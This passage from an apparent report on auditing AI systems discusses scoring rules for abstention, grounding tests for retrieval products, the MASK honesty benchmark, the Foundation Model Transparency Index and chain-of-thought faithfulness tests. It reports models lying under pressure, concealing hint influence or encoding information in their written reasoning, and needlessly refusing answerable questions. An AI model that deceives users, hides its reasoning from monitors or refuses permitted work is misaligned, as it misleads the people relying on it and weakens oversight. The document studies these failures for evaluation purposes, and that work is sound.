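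The claim that accuracy rewards guessing is hard to dispute because it follows from arithmetic. It is also plausible that this scoring keeps models hallucinating, but the paper supports this with reasoning about incentives, not with an experiment that changed the scoring and measured the effect. The paper also identifies a cause unrelated to scoring. Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

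Scoring rules differ in how they treat abstentions. Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect answers and *a* the number of abstentions. Suppose we ask two systems the same 1,000 questions. System A gets 600 right and 350 wrong and abstains on 50. System B gets 450 right and 100 wrong and abstains on 450.

| Measure | Formula | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + i + a) | 60% | 45% |
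| SimpleQA F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Omniscience Index | 100(c − i) / (all questions) | 25 | 35 |
| Penalty score, k = 4, per 100 questions | 100(c − 4i) / (all questions) | −80 | +5 |

A leads on the first two measures and B on the others, although nobody has changed a single answer.

The F-score is the harmonic mean (an average pulled toward the lower number) of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. These shares are 60% and 63% for A, and 45% and 82% for B. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that a model can exploit the F-score by guessing whenever it is at least 50% sure, but their formula rewards guessing at even lower confidence. The F-score equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the sum of all questions and attempted questions. An abstention therefore adds 1 to the denominator, while an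 answer adds 2 to the denominator and, if right, 2 to the numerator. On average, answering scores better than abstaining whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the system's F-score. System A, with an F-score of 0.62, gains from any guess with better than about a 31% chance of being right.

The penalty rule discourages guessing at low confidence. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *k* points, so *c* correct and *i* wrong answers give a total of c − ki. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p > k/(k + 1). This threshold is 50% for k = 1, 80% for k = 4, and 90% for k = 9. Kalai and colleagues express the same rule by choosing a confidence threshold *t* and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2.

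The Omniscience Index is the penalty rule with k = 1 on a scale from −100 to 100. Partly correct answers count toward the total number of questions but neither earn nor lose points. When the test appeared, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest Index, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. Of the questions GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it got 81% wrong and abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the rest. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that abstained from every question would score 0 and rank fourth, so the Index should always be reported with the share of questions attempted.

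### Choosing the penalty

Systems A and B tie at k = 0.6, with A scoring higher at smaller values of k and B at larger ones. A attempted 400 more questions than B and got 150 more right and 250 more wrong, so its success rate on the extra answers was 37.5%. That equals the confidence threshold implied by k = 0.6, so A is the better choice only for someone who would accept extra answers that are wrong more often than right. Rankings of real models can also depend on the penalty. In the 2024 SimpleQA results, GPT-4o beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the F-score by 38.4 to 35.0, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher at any penalty above about 0.38.

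The choice of *k* is a judgement about harm, so whoever is accountable for that harm should make it. For the assistant, this is the city's benefits service, ideally after consulting people who advise claimants. The supplier should not choose *k*, because it knows whether its product tends to answer or abstain and could pick a value that favours it. The auditor should not choose alone either, but can ask for the city's reasons and insist that it set the value before anyone sees the results.

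The penalty *k* is based on the losses from the three outcomes. It is the extra loss from a wrong answer compared with an abstention, divided by the loss a right answer avoids compared with an abstention. Suppose an abstention sends a resident to a telephone line for 20 minutes, a right answer saves that call, and a wrong answer leads to an average of 100 minutes spent on corrected forms and appeals. Then *k* is (100 − 20)/20, which is 4. A wrong answer about opening hours does less harm than one about an appeal deadline, so the city may want a different penalty for each kind of question.

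Kalai and colleagues agree that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They would accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds if the instructions to the model state them. That is sensible for a general benchmark, but an audit usually concerns one application with known users, and a rough estimate of harm is better than none. The city may not need a precise estimate. B is better than A whether k is 2 or 6, so officials who disagree about which value to use can still agree that B is better. A's total falls below zero once k exceeds about 1.7, and B's once k exceeds 4.5, so the disagreement matters only if they are also asking whether B is worth having at all.

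Whether auditors should tell the system the scoring rule depends on the claim the audit is meant to support. Stating the threshold tests whether a system can adjust its caution to instructions. Do Rosario and colleagues withheld their scoring rule from the products they tested because they wanted to measure the behaviour customers get. Withholding the rule is also the better choice for an audit of the city's assistant.

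### Calibration and needless abstention

A system can abstain well only if it can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. First, they asked models to state a confidence with each answer. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Second, they asked a model each question 100 times and used the frequency of its most common answer as a measure of its confidence. By this measure, OpenAI's o1-preview was the best calibrated model, and the accuracy of its most common answers roughly matched their frequency.

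Calibration does not measure how much a system knows. A system that got 40% of its answers right and reported 40% confidence in each would be perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence scores would be useless for deciding which answers to trust. Kalai and colleagues propose a more practical check called behavioural calibration. The auditor runs the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds, such as 50%, 75% and 90%, and sees whether the system abstains more and errs less as the threshold rises. This tests the system's decision to answer without requiring it to put a number on its confidence.

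Abstentions can be mistakes. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) separates abstentions that avoid an error from those that withhold a correct answer. It compares a model before and after training meant to reduce hallucination, and counts an abstention as needless if the original model answered the question correctly. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right. Recall is the number of right answers divided by the sum of right answers and needless abstentions.

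One of their results shows why both precision and recall are necessary. Google's small open model Gemma-2-9B answered 77.0% of a set of trivia questions correctly and 22.0% wrongly. After it was trained to refuse the kinds of questions it had got wrong, it answered only 6.9% wrongly, and precision rose from 77.8% to 90.3%. But it abstained on 28.8% of the questions, and nearly half of those abstentions (13.4% of all questions) were on questions it had previously answered correctly. These lost answers left recall at 82.8%, and an auditor who reported only precision would have missed them.

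Auditors can seldom use this method on commercial models because they don't have the earlier version. Even when they do, a right answer from the earlier version may have been a lucky guess. Needless abstentions are easier to find when the system is supposed to answer from documents, because the auditor can check whether the documents contain the answer.

### Answers from a supplied source

The city's assistant probably uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. An auditor can then test whether the answer follows from the passages, which is easier than testing whether it is true. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether long responses are accurate to a document in the prompt and do what the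 user asked.

A correct answer does not prove that a system used its documents, because the model may have learned the fact in training. To test for this, Do Rosario and colleagues used "canaries", questions whose answers are not in the documents. They gave three commercial RAG products the same 1,000 documents, one for each question in SimpleQA Verified. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to state the answer, so the researchers kept those questions as canaries. A grounded system should decline to answer all 18. They asked each product these questions three times, for 54 trials per product.

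| System | Correct | Abstained | Correct when it answered | Canary trials answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini RAG | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 98.1% |
| OpenAI RAG | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 22.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai RAG | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 16.7% |

OpenAI's product uses GPT-5.4, which got only 28.6% right without documents, so the documents made a large difference. The three products were about equally reliable when they answered, but differed much more in what they did when the answer was missing from the documents. Gemini's product answered 53 of the 54 canary trials and got 33 right. Answering anyway looks like success on a test of public facts, but it is dangerous when the documents are a city's own rules, because the model may have learned nothing about them, or may have learned rules that are years out of date or from another city.

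The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products, though they ranked a competitor first and released their records. They also disclose a flaw in the comparison: OpenAI's and Gemini's products were told to decline when the documents had no answer, but CustomGPT.ai's was not. With only 18 distinct canaries, the rates are rough, and the gap between 22.2% and 16.7% could easily be chance, although Gemini's rate is far from both.

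Their scoring also combines correctness with grounding. A correct answer to a canary counts as wrong and loses 4 points, which puts OpenAI's product at 0.86 points per question and Gemini's at 0.79. If they had scored canary answers only for correctness, the published rates would give about 0.87 and 0.85. Most of the difference between the products therefore comes from grounding rather than false statements. An auditor would do better to report the two separately, because a customer may care about only one.

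An auditor can also use the same documents to test for excessive caution. In a third of its failures in early trials, CustomGPT.ai's product declined to answer even though the passages it had retrieved contained the answer. The city's auditor can test for both faults by asking questions that the documents answer and many more than 18 that they don't. Someone must also check the documents for errors such as the old leaflet's £10,000 limit.

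### Long answers, claim by claim

Residents also ask questions that need longer answers, such as how to appeal. A reply may contain a dozen claims, some true and some false, so a single mark for the whole reply is crude. The usual solution is to divide the reply into separate claims, check each against a reliable source, and report the share that the source supports. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) is one such method. LongFact is a set of open-ended prompts for testing long replies.

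Suppose the assistant explains an appeal in ten claims, and nine are right. It scores 90%, but if the wrong claim is the deadline, a resident who relies on the reply may lose the appeal. Kalai and colleagues suggest either treating any reply with at least one falsehood as an error or counting degrees of error. If 95% of claims are right and the errors are independent, only about 60% of ten-claim replies contain no error (0.95^10), so the two methods give very different scores. An auditor should report both and list in advance the claims on which a mistake would do serious harm.

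The share of supported claims also ignores omissions. A reply with one true sentence scores 100%, even if it never mentions that there is a deadline. To measure omissions, auditors can list beforehand the facts an adequate reply must contain and report how many appear. This takes more work than marking short answers, because someone who knows the rules must write the list and a person or a model must judge every claim. Short-answer tests cannot be assumed to be a substitute, because Wei and colleagues say that nobody knows whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

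### Whether a system says what it believes

The tests described so far compare a system's statements with the facts or with a document. A test of honesty compares them with the system's beliefs, and the best developed one is MASK, by Ren and colleagues. They criticize developers for often presenting truthfulness benchmarks as tests of honesty, although a model can score higher on these benchmarks just by knowing more. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending that someone accept it as true.

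People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so MASK uses a working definition. A model's belief is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to answer otherwise. Each of the 1,500 test items concerns a proposition with a known answer, for example that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. The researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions on related details. If the answers conflict or the model has no answer, they record that it has no belief, and none of its statements about that proposition can count as lies.

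They then present the same proposition in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. These pressure prompts are handwritten and fall into six types. Some give the model a role and a reason to misstate a widely known fact, and others ask it to confirm a falsehood it has just told. Some supply private facts in the instructions and encourage the model to give the user a false account; for these prompts, the supplied facts are used in place of the model's belief. The remaining types ask the model to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation.

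A separate language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the value from the reply given under pressure with the tested model's belief. A mismatch counts as a lie. An evasive reply or a refusal counts as neither honest nor a lie. The researchers marked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated result on 86.4% of them, so differences of one or two percentage points between models mean little.

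They tested 30 models, of which these are six:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Evaded, refused or no belief | Lied at least once in ten tries | Accuracy of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 44.9% | 72.1% |
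| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 42.1% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 35.8% | 23.0% |

Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most often honest of the 30 models, was openly honest in fewer than half the cases. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers selected situations likely to elicit lies and included an item only if an AI had given a deceptive reply to it. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier.

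The paper's best-known finding is that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score (1 means that two rankings match exactly, and −1 that one reverses the other). The second figure can be misleading because the honesty score is the share of cases without a lie. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%, mainly because the tiny model often had no belief to contradict or gave no clear reply. When the researchers left out the cases without a belief, the negative correlation weakened, and on the version with ten tries it disappeared. The evidence therefore supports the claim that size did not make models more honest, but only weakly supports the stronger claim that it made them less honest.

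Two simple remedies helped somewhat, but neither came close to ending the lies. Adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty scores of two Llama 2 models by 12.2% and 8.8%. Adjusting the models' internal representations towards those they produce under honest prompts raised the scores by 6.6% and 13.1%.

Some of what MASK counts as lying looks more like acting or following orders. If a user asks for disinformation and the model writes it, the user knows that the text is false, so the model has not deceived the user. If a company's instructions give the model a persona with something to hide, the falsehood may be part of the role. The benchmark's rules partly address this by excluding obvious role-play, fiction and prompts that directly order the model to lie, and by requiring a realistic setting in which the output could mislead somebody. MASK also counts a model that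 declines to discuss a secret as evasive, not as lying. But the researchers concede that they built the intention to mislead into the situations and did not check for it in each reply.

The MASK paper also reports a test in which GPT-4o, after replying under pressure, was asked outside the scenario whether its previous answer had been true. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This is good evidence that the model's statements contradicted what it would otherwise say. It does not settle the objection about role-play, because a model that had only been playing a role would also say afterwards that its answer was untrue.

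An auditor can avoid much of the dispute by reporting each type of situation separately and giving most weight to those in which the system misleads the person relying on it. Suppose the supplier's instructions tell the city's assistant not to mention a hardship fund, and a resident asks whether one exists. "I can't discuss that" is an evasion, while "No, there isn't one" is a lie if the assistant says otherwise when asked neutrally. The lie has the same effect on the resident, who leaves without applying, whether the supplier ordered it or the model was playing a part. The assistant could also reply with a helpful list of every source of support except the fund, which MASK would miss because it counts only explicit falsehoods. To detect that omission, the auditor needs a list of the facts that an adequate answer must contain.

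## Measuring transparency

Suppose the city's assistant tells a resident that she cannot claim housing benefit. She wants to know why. The benefits service wants to know which questions the assistant handles badly and when the supplier will next change the model. A privacy regulator wants to know whether residents' conversations end up in the training data. All three want transparency, but each needs a different kind of information:

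- Developer disclosure is what the company that built the model publishes about its data, computing power, tests and policies. Regulators, researchers and buyers need it to compare companies and to hold them to their statements.
- User information is what a product's customers and users receive about it, such as its known limits, its permitted uses and notice of changes. The city needs it to run the assistant properly. Residents need it to know that a reply is not an official decision.
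- Output insight is an account of how the system arrived at one particular output. A resident needs it to decide whether to appeal, and an appeals officer needs it to find out what went wrong.

A company can provide one of these without the others. For example, a developer might publish a long technical report that few residents would read, while the assistant built on its model cannot explain a refusal.

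Auditors score developer disclosure and most user information with a checklist, because the evidence is in documents rather than the system's replies. They need experiments to measure output insight, because any explanation the system gives is itself an output and may be false.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The best-known checklist is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced since 2023. Foundation models are large models on which companies build many products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which came out in December 2025 and appears to be the latest as of autumn 2026.

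The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators in three groups. The 34 upstream indicators cover what goes into a model, including data, human labour, computing power, energy and money. The 30 model indicators cover the model's properties, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model and for what, the developer's rules for its use, and how the developer monitors it after release. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate disclosure.

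Every indicator is worth one point, so the number of indicators on a topic determines its weight. Data acquisition has 12 indicators, while accountability (review bodies, whistleblower protection and commitments to governments) has 3. The total also mixes developer disclosure with information for users, such as change logs and data deletion policies. The city would learn more from the dozen or so indicators that affect its residents than from the supplier's or the developer's total.

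For the 2025 edition, the researchers asked 23 companies to report on each indicator, and seven agreed. The researchers wrote the reports for six others themselves, using company websites, technical papers, code repositories and regulatory filings. They also had an AI agent search the same kinds of source. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed for 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found for 8. The researchers still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant. An auditor who writes "not disclosed" after a single search should therefore expect to be wrong fairly often.

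Two researchers then independently scored each of the 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Two people who give out few points will often agree by chance, so the raw percentage overstates how reliable the scoring was. Companies averaged about 31 points at this stage, which implies a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.75. This is good agreement, but a gap of two or three points between companies still doesn't mean much.

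Finally, the researchers sent each company its scored report and gave it a week for an initial response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of this increase was a real gain in transparency, because the researchers publish the reports and anyone can read what a company has added.

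### One indicator, from definition to point

Train-test overlap is the extent to which a model's training data contains the questions later used to test it. A model trained on those questions may score well because it has memorized the answers. Outsiders usually cannot measure the overlap because they do not have the training data. Under the index, a developer earns the point if it measures the overlap between the training data and the data used to evaluate the model's capabilities, and discloses the result.

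A developer might write, "We removed well-known tests from our training data." This describes a precaution but gives no measurement, so both scorers should enter 0. During the response period, the developer might then run a comparison and add, "Of the 1,000 questions in our main test, 42 also appear in the training data. The model scores 71% with them and 69% without them." The score then changes from 0 to 1 because the developer has given a measurement that readers can use.

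None of the 13 companies earned this point in 2025, although 12 of them published the results of capability tests. Even IBM did not earn it, although Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company to give outsiders access to its training data and enough detail to replicate it. An earlier paper, *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found more disclosure, with developers reporting the overlap for 9 of 30 models. It counted four of those because their developers had released the training data under open licences, which lets anyone measure the overlap.

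### The 2025 results

| Company | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Index researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
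| Alibaba | – | 26 | Index researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index researchers |
| Midjourney | – | 14 | Index researchers |
| xAI | – | 14 | Index researchers |

Companies earned an average of 40.7 out of 100 points. They disclosed the least about what goes into their models, earning on average 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, compared with 13.8 of the 30 model points and 17.8 of the 36 downstream points. They earned only 15% of the points on the size, languages, subject matter and availability of training data. Every company published its terms of use and a change log, which help the company in court or help its customers.

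IBM earned all 34 upstream points, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues infer that disclosure depends mostly on how much a company cares about it, since nothing in the industry prevents a very high or very low score. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list, but it is weaker evidence about how much disclosure would hurt other companies. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand such information before they buy, and it isn't facing the copyright suits that give some rivals a reason to withhold information about their data.

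Transparency is different from openness, which means that anyone can download a model's weights. The five companies with open flagship models scored higher on average than the other eight. But DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released their weights and scored 32, 31 and 26, while Writer kept its weights private and scored 72. A city that chooses an open model for the sake of transparency may learn very little about how the developer trained it.

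### Did transparency really fall?

The average was 58 in 2024, so it fell 17 points in about a year and a half. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reported the drop as a decline in disclosure, but the set of companies, the indicators and who wrote the reports had all changed between the two editions.

Most of the drop comes from a change in which companies were scored. The 2024 edition covered 14 developers, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2024). Five of them are missing from the 2025 edition, including the BigCode project, whose StarCoder model had the top score of 85, as CIO Dive reported. The four companies added in 2025 averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a drop of about 6 points.

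The smaller drop of 6 points understates how far a typical large developer's score fell. IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the average for the other seven companies fell from 54.0 to 39.4.

Scores also depend on who writes the report. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. The average for the other seven fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1, although five of them lost points.

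The change in indicators is the hardest to adjust for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index after 6 months* (2024) explains that the 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for each. For 2025, the researchers kept only 9 of them unchanged, made 36 by adapting others, and wrote 55 new ones. Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. To claim that outsiders could reproduce a test, it had to have published the code and prompts.

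Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each type of data. A company that lacks a figure, such as the energy used by a rented data centre, can earn the point by saying so and naming the firm that has it. The totals therefore do not measure how much companies' behaviour changed. Measuring that would require scoring the 2024 reports against the 2025 indicators.

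Better evidence comes from comparing what the same company disclosed about the same subject in both years. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported that training took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It also reported its carbon emissions and the size of its training data, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these figures. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Meta gave the type and number of chips it used in 2024, but in 2025 it gave only the type and the total hours they ran.

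Each edition examines a new flagship model. These companies did not retract what they had published about the old model, but they stopped publishing the same information for the new one. Mistral, by contrast, correctly lost the point for open weights because it had moved from an open model to a closed one. Several large developers did become less transparent between 2024 and 2025, but the 17-point drop greatly overstates how much.

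### What a point is worth

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues give two explanations for the gap. A company that answers 100 questions publishes information that nobody could have found before, such as a chart of the teams that build its models. Companies that refuse to write a report may also already be more secretive.

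The researchers tested the second explanation on six indicators whose evidence must already be public, such as whether the developer has released the weights. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these 6 points, and those that refused averaged 3.5. The companies that refused were indeed less open, but this gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores. Writing a report therefore probably raised scores a good deal, though six indicators and 13 companies are too few to determine how much.

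*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) criticises the 2024 edition for relying on developers' cooperation and self-reported information, when real transparency depends on what people can find and verify. The objection to relying on cooperation is only partly fair. Once the researchers publish a company's report, the information is public and the company deserves the points. But two companies with equally good public documents can still get different scores because only one had staff free to fill in the form. An auditor comparing suppliers should either get a completed form from all of them or search for the information on all of them.

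A more serious problem is that a company earns the same point whether what it discloses is good or bad, and whether or not anyone has verified it. One indicator requires a developer to disclose the measures it takes to stop people copying its model's weights. Eight of the 13 companies earned this point, but a company with weak measures could also earn it by describing them in enough detail. (Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level gives attackers little or no help.) IBM published its model's results on seven kinds of harm, which ranged from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception (higher is better). It would have earned the same point with results of 0.30.

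A transparency score should credit a company for admitting a fault, since the admission is itself transparent. The score does not measure how well the company behaves. A low score does not prove bad conduct either, as *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores model providers on public disclosures, also notes.

A yes-or-no score also hides differences of degree. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave exact numbers for two types of chip, but in 2025 it wrote only that it had used about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google. According to Wan and colleagues, changes like this made disclosures less precise without lowering scores. Google often explained why it was withholding something, for example that details of its data could help someone poison the data, but an explained refusal scores 0, the same as saying nothing.

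### Graded scales

Graded scales can record such differences. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, scores transparency on 21 questions based on the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. Each question is worth up to two points, for a maximum of 42. The 39 models scored between 18 and 38, with an average of 26.9. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the AI Act in mind, scored highest.

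Two of OpenAI's open models scored 31 out of 42 (74%) on this test, while OpenAI scored 35 out of 100 on the Stanford index. These results are compatible because the index covered a different model, o3, and also included questions about the company. A city buying a product should look for a score for the model inside that product, because the developer's score for its flagship model may be much higher or lower.

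Grades can also measure the quality of a single document. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, graded five of the training data summaries that EU law requires developers to publish. Four passed, and Apertus received the top grade. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. They found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

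IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE, defines a separate transparency scale for each of five groups who need information: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no transparency, to 5.

On the scale for users, level 1 requires accessible information about how the system works, with examples of what it will do. Level 2 requires interactive material that lets users practise. Level 3 requires that users can ask the system why it just did something, and level 4 requires that they can ask what it would do in a given situation. Level 5 requires a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs. An auditor might put the city's assistant at level 3 for residents, because it has a "why?" button, and at level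 1 for investigators, because it keeps poor logs. As with the four dimensions, the auditor should not average these levels, especially since the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 3 to 4.

The international standard ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy, or structured list, of the information that people may need about an AI system. It has separate categories for the system's context, the system as a whole, its models and its datasets, but no levels of transparency. An auditor can take checklist items from ISO/IEC 12792 and use the groups in IEEE 7001 to decide who should receive each one.

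Neither standard spares the auditor the work of checking whether the information is true. One solution is to record separately what the supplier publishes, what it tells the customer and what the auditor has confirmed. For the city's assistant, three lines of such a record might look like this:

| Item | Published | Told to the city | Confirmed by the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics the assistant handles badly | General warning | List of six topics | Tests found a seventh |
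| Use of residents' conversations for training | Nothing | "Never", in the contract | Not examined |
| Changes of model | Nothing | Nothing | Records show four in a year |

A yes-or-no score of published information would be 1 out of 3, but it would not show that the supplier changed the model four times without telling the city, which is what the city most needs to know.

### Testing an explanation

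The assistant's "why?" button can satisfy a checklist by producing any explanation. The resident also needs the explanation to be faithful, meaning it reflects what actually determined the output. Language models are very good at writing plausible reasons, so an auditor cannot judge faithfulness from the explanation alone.

The usual test is to change one part of the input and see whether the explanation reports its influence on the decision. Suppose the auditor takes 200 applications and asks the assistant for a decision and a reason for each. The auditor then changes only the postcode and asks again, and 30 decisions change. In only 3 of those 30 cases does either explanation mention where the applicant lives. In the other 27, the explanations cite savings or missing documents, which were the same both times.

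Some of the 30 decisions might have changed anyway, since language models often give different answers to the same prompt. The auditor therefore also submits the original applications twice. If 6 decisions differ between the two runs, the postcode probably accounts for about 24 of the 30 changes, and the assistant mentioned its influence in about one in eight of those cases.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a statement that a professor favoured option A, or the answer itself in data attached to the question. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought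 acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

Both models date from early 2025. The figures apply only to cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, so they do not mean that 61% to 75% of all written reasoning is false. A model can often use a hint without having to write anything down. But when a hint did change the answer, a reader who relied on the written steps would usually have missed its influence.

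Such a test can reveal only the influences the auditor thinks of trying. If the assistant passes the test for postcodes, its explanations may still omit the effect of a foreign surname. Mentioning a factor doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, because a model might list every detail of an application whether it mattered or not. To guard against this, the auditor can check how often explanations mention the postcode when changing it had no effect.

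Another way to test explanations is to check whether they help people predict what a system will do next. If the assistant says that it refused a claim because the applicant's savings were above £16,000, it should approve the same claim with savings of £9,000. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al.) evaluated 18 leading models and found that their explanations helped predict their behaviour. This is compatible with the low figures for hints, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the others correctly. Prediction may be the more useful test for residents who want to know what would change the decision.

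### Testing written-out reasoning

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. Each needs its own test, so a single faithfulness score will not capture all three.

| What goes wrong | How to test for it | What suggests a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer and then writes reasons to fit it | Add a cue that changes the answer | The reasoning does not mention the cue |
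| Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words do not describe the computation | Alter or remove parts of the reasoning | The answer does not depend on the steps as the text implies |
| The model encodes information in its choice of words | Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning | The model does worse at the task |

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that an applicant has £12,000 in savings, that the limit is £16,000 and that she therefore qualifies. The auditor changes £12,000 to £21,000 and lets the model continue. If it still concludes that she qualifies, the written figure probably did not determine its conclusion. But the model may have gone back to the application and corrected the figure, so the auditor should read what it writes next before counting the case as a failure.

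The difficulty of the task affects the result. A model can answer an easy question without written steps, so altering them may not change its answer. When a task is too hard to do without writing, the model has to depend more on the written steps. An auditor should therefore test the reasoning on cases about as hard as those in which people will rely on it. A good result on complicated overpayment disputes would not show that the reasoning is faithful for simple questions about savings, or vice versa.

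Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish an average score for how readable a model's reasoning is, from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A language model would assign the scores after people had checked its marking against their own. Reasoning that scores 4 could still be unfaithful, and its readability may even make that harder to notice.

Davies and Bearman examined disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none reported a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness differently, so a buyer cannot compare the results. Google DeepMind has published research on faithfulness but does not regularly include such tests in its safety reports. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written-out reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially less informative to people monitoring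 it than that of earlier models.

An outside auditor can do only what their access allows. Many products show users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and a summary may leave out the sentence that mentions the postcode. The developer may have good reasons to withhold the original reasoning, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend that developers give it to qualified outsiders under agreed terms, as some have already done for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. To alter the reasoning and run the model from that point, the auditor also needs the developer's cooperation or a model with open weights. If the city's supplier can arrange neither, the auditor can still run the postcode test through the ordinary product, and should report the result as a finding about the explanations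 that residents see.

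## Measuring information security

In 2023, Mökander and colleagues defined information security only in terms of the extraction of training data. Brundage and colleagues used a wider definition in 2026 that also covers stolen weights and user data. The wider definition suits the city better because its supplier may not have trained a model on residents' letters, but it certainly stores their conversations and lets the assistant look up their files.

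An auditor can collect two kinds of evidence. In an outcome test, the auditor tries to cause the harm and records whether it happens. In a review of controls, the auditor checks that safeguards exist and that people use them. How useful each kind of evidence is depends on the asset.

| Asset | Example in the city | Outcome test | Review of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Old letters used to tune the model | Whether the model reveals texts from its training | What the supplier removed before training |
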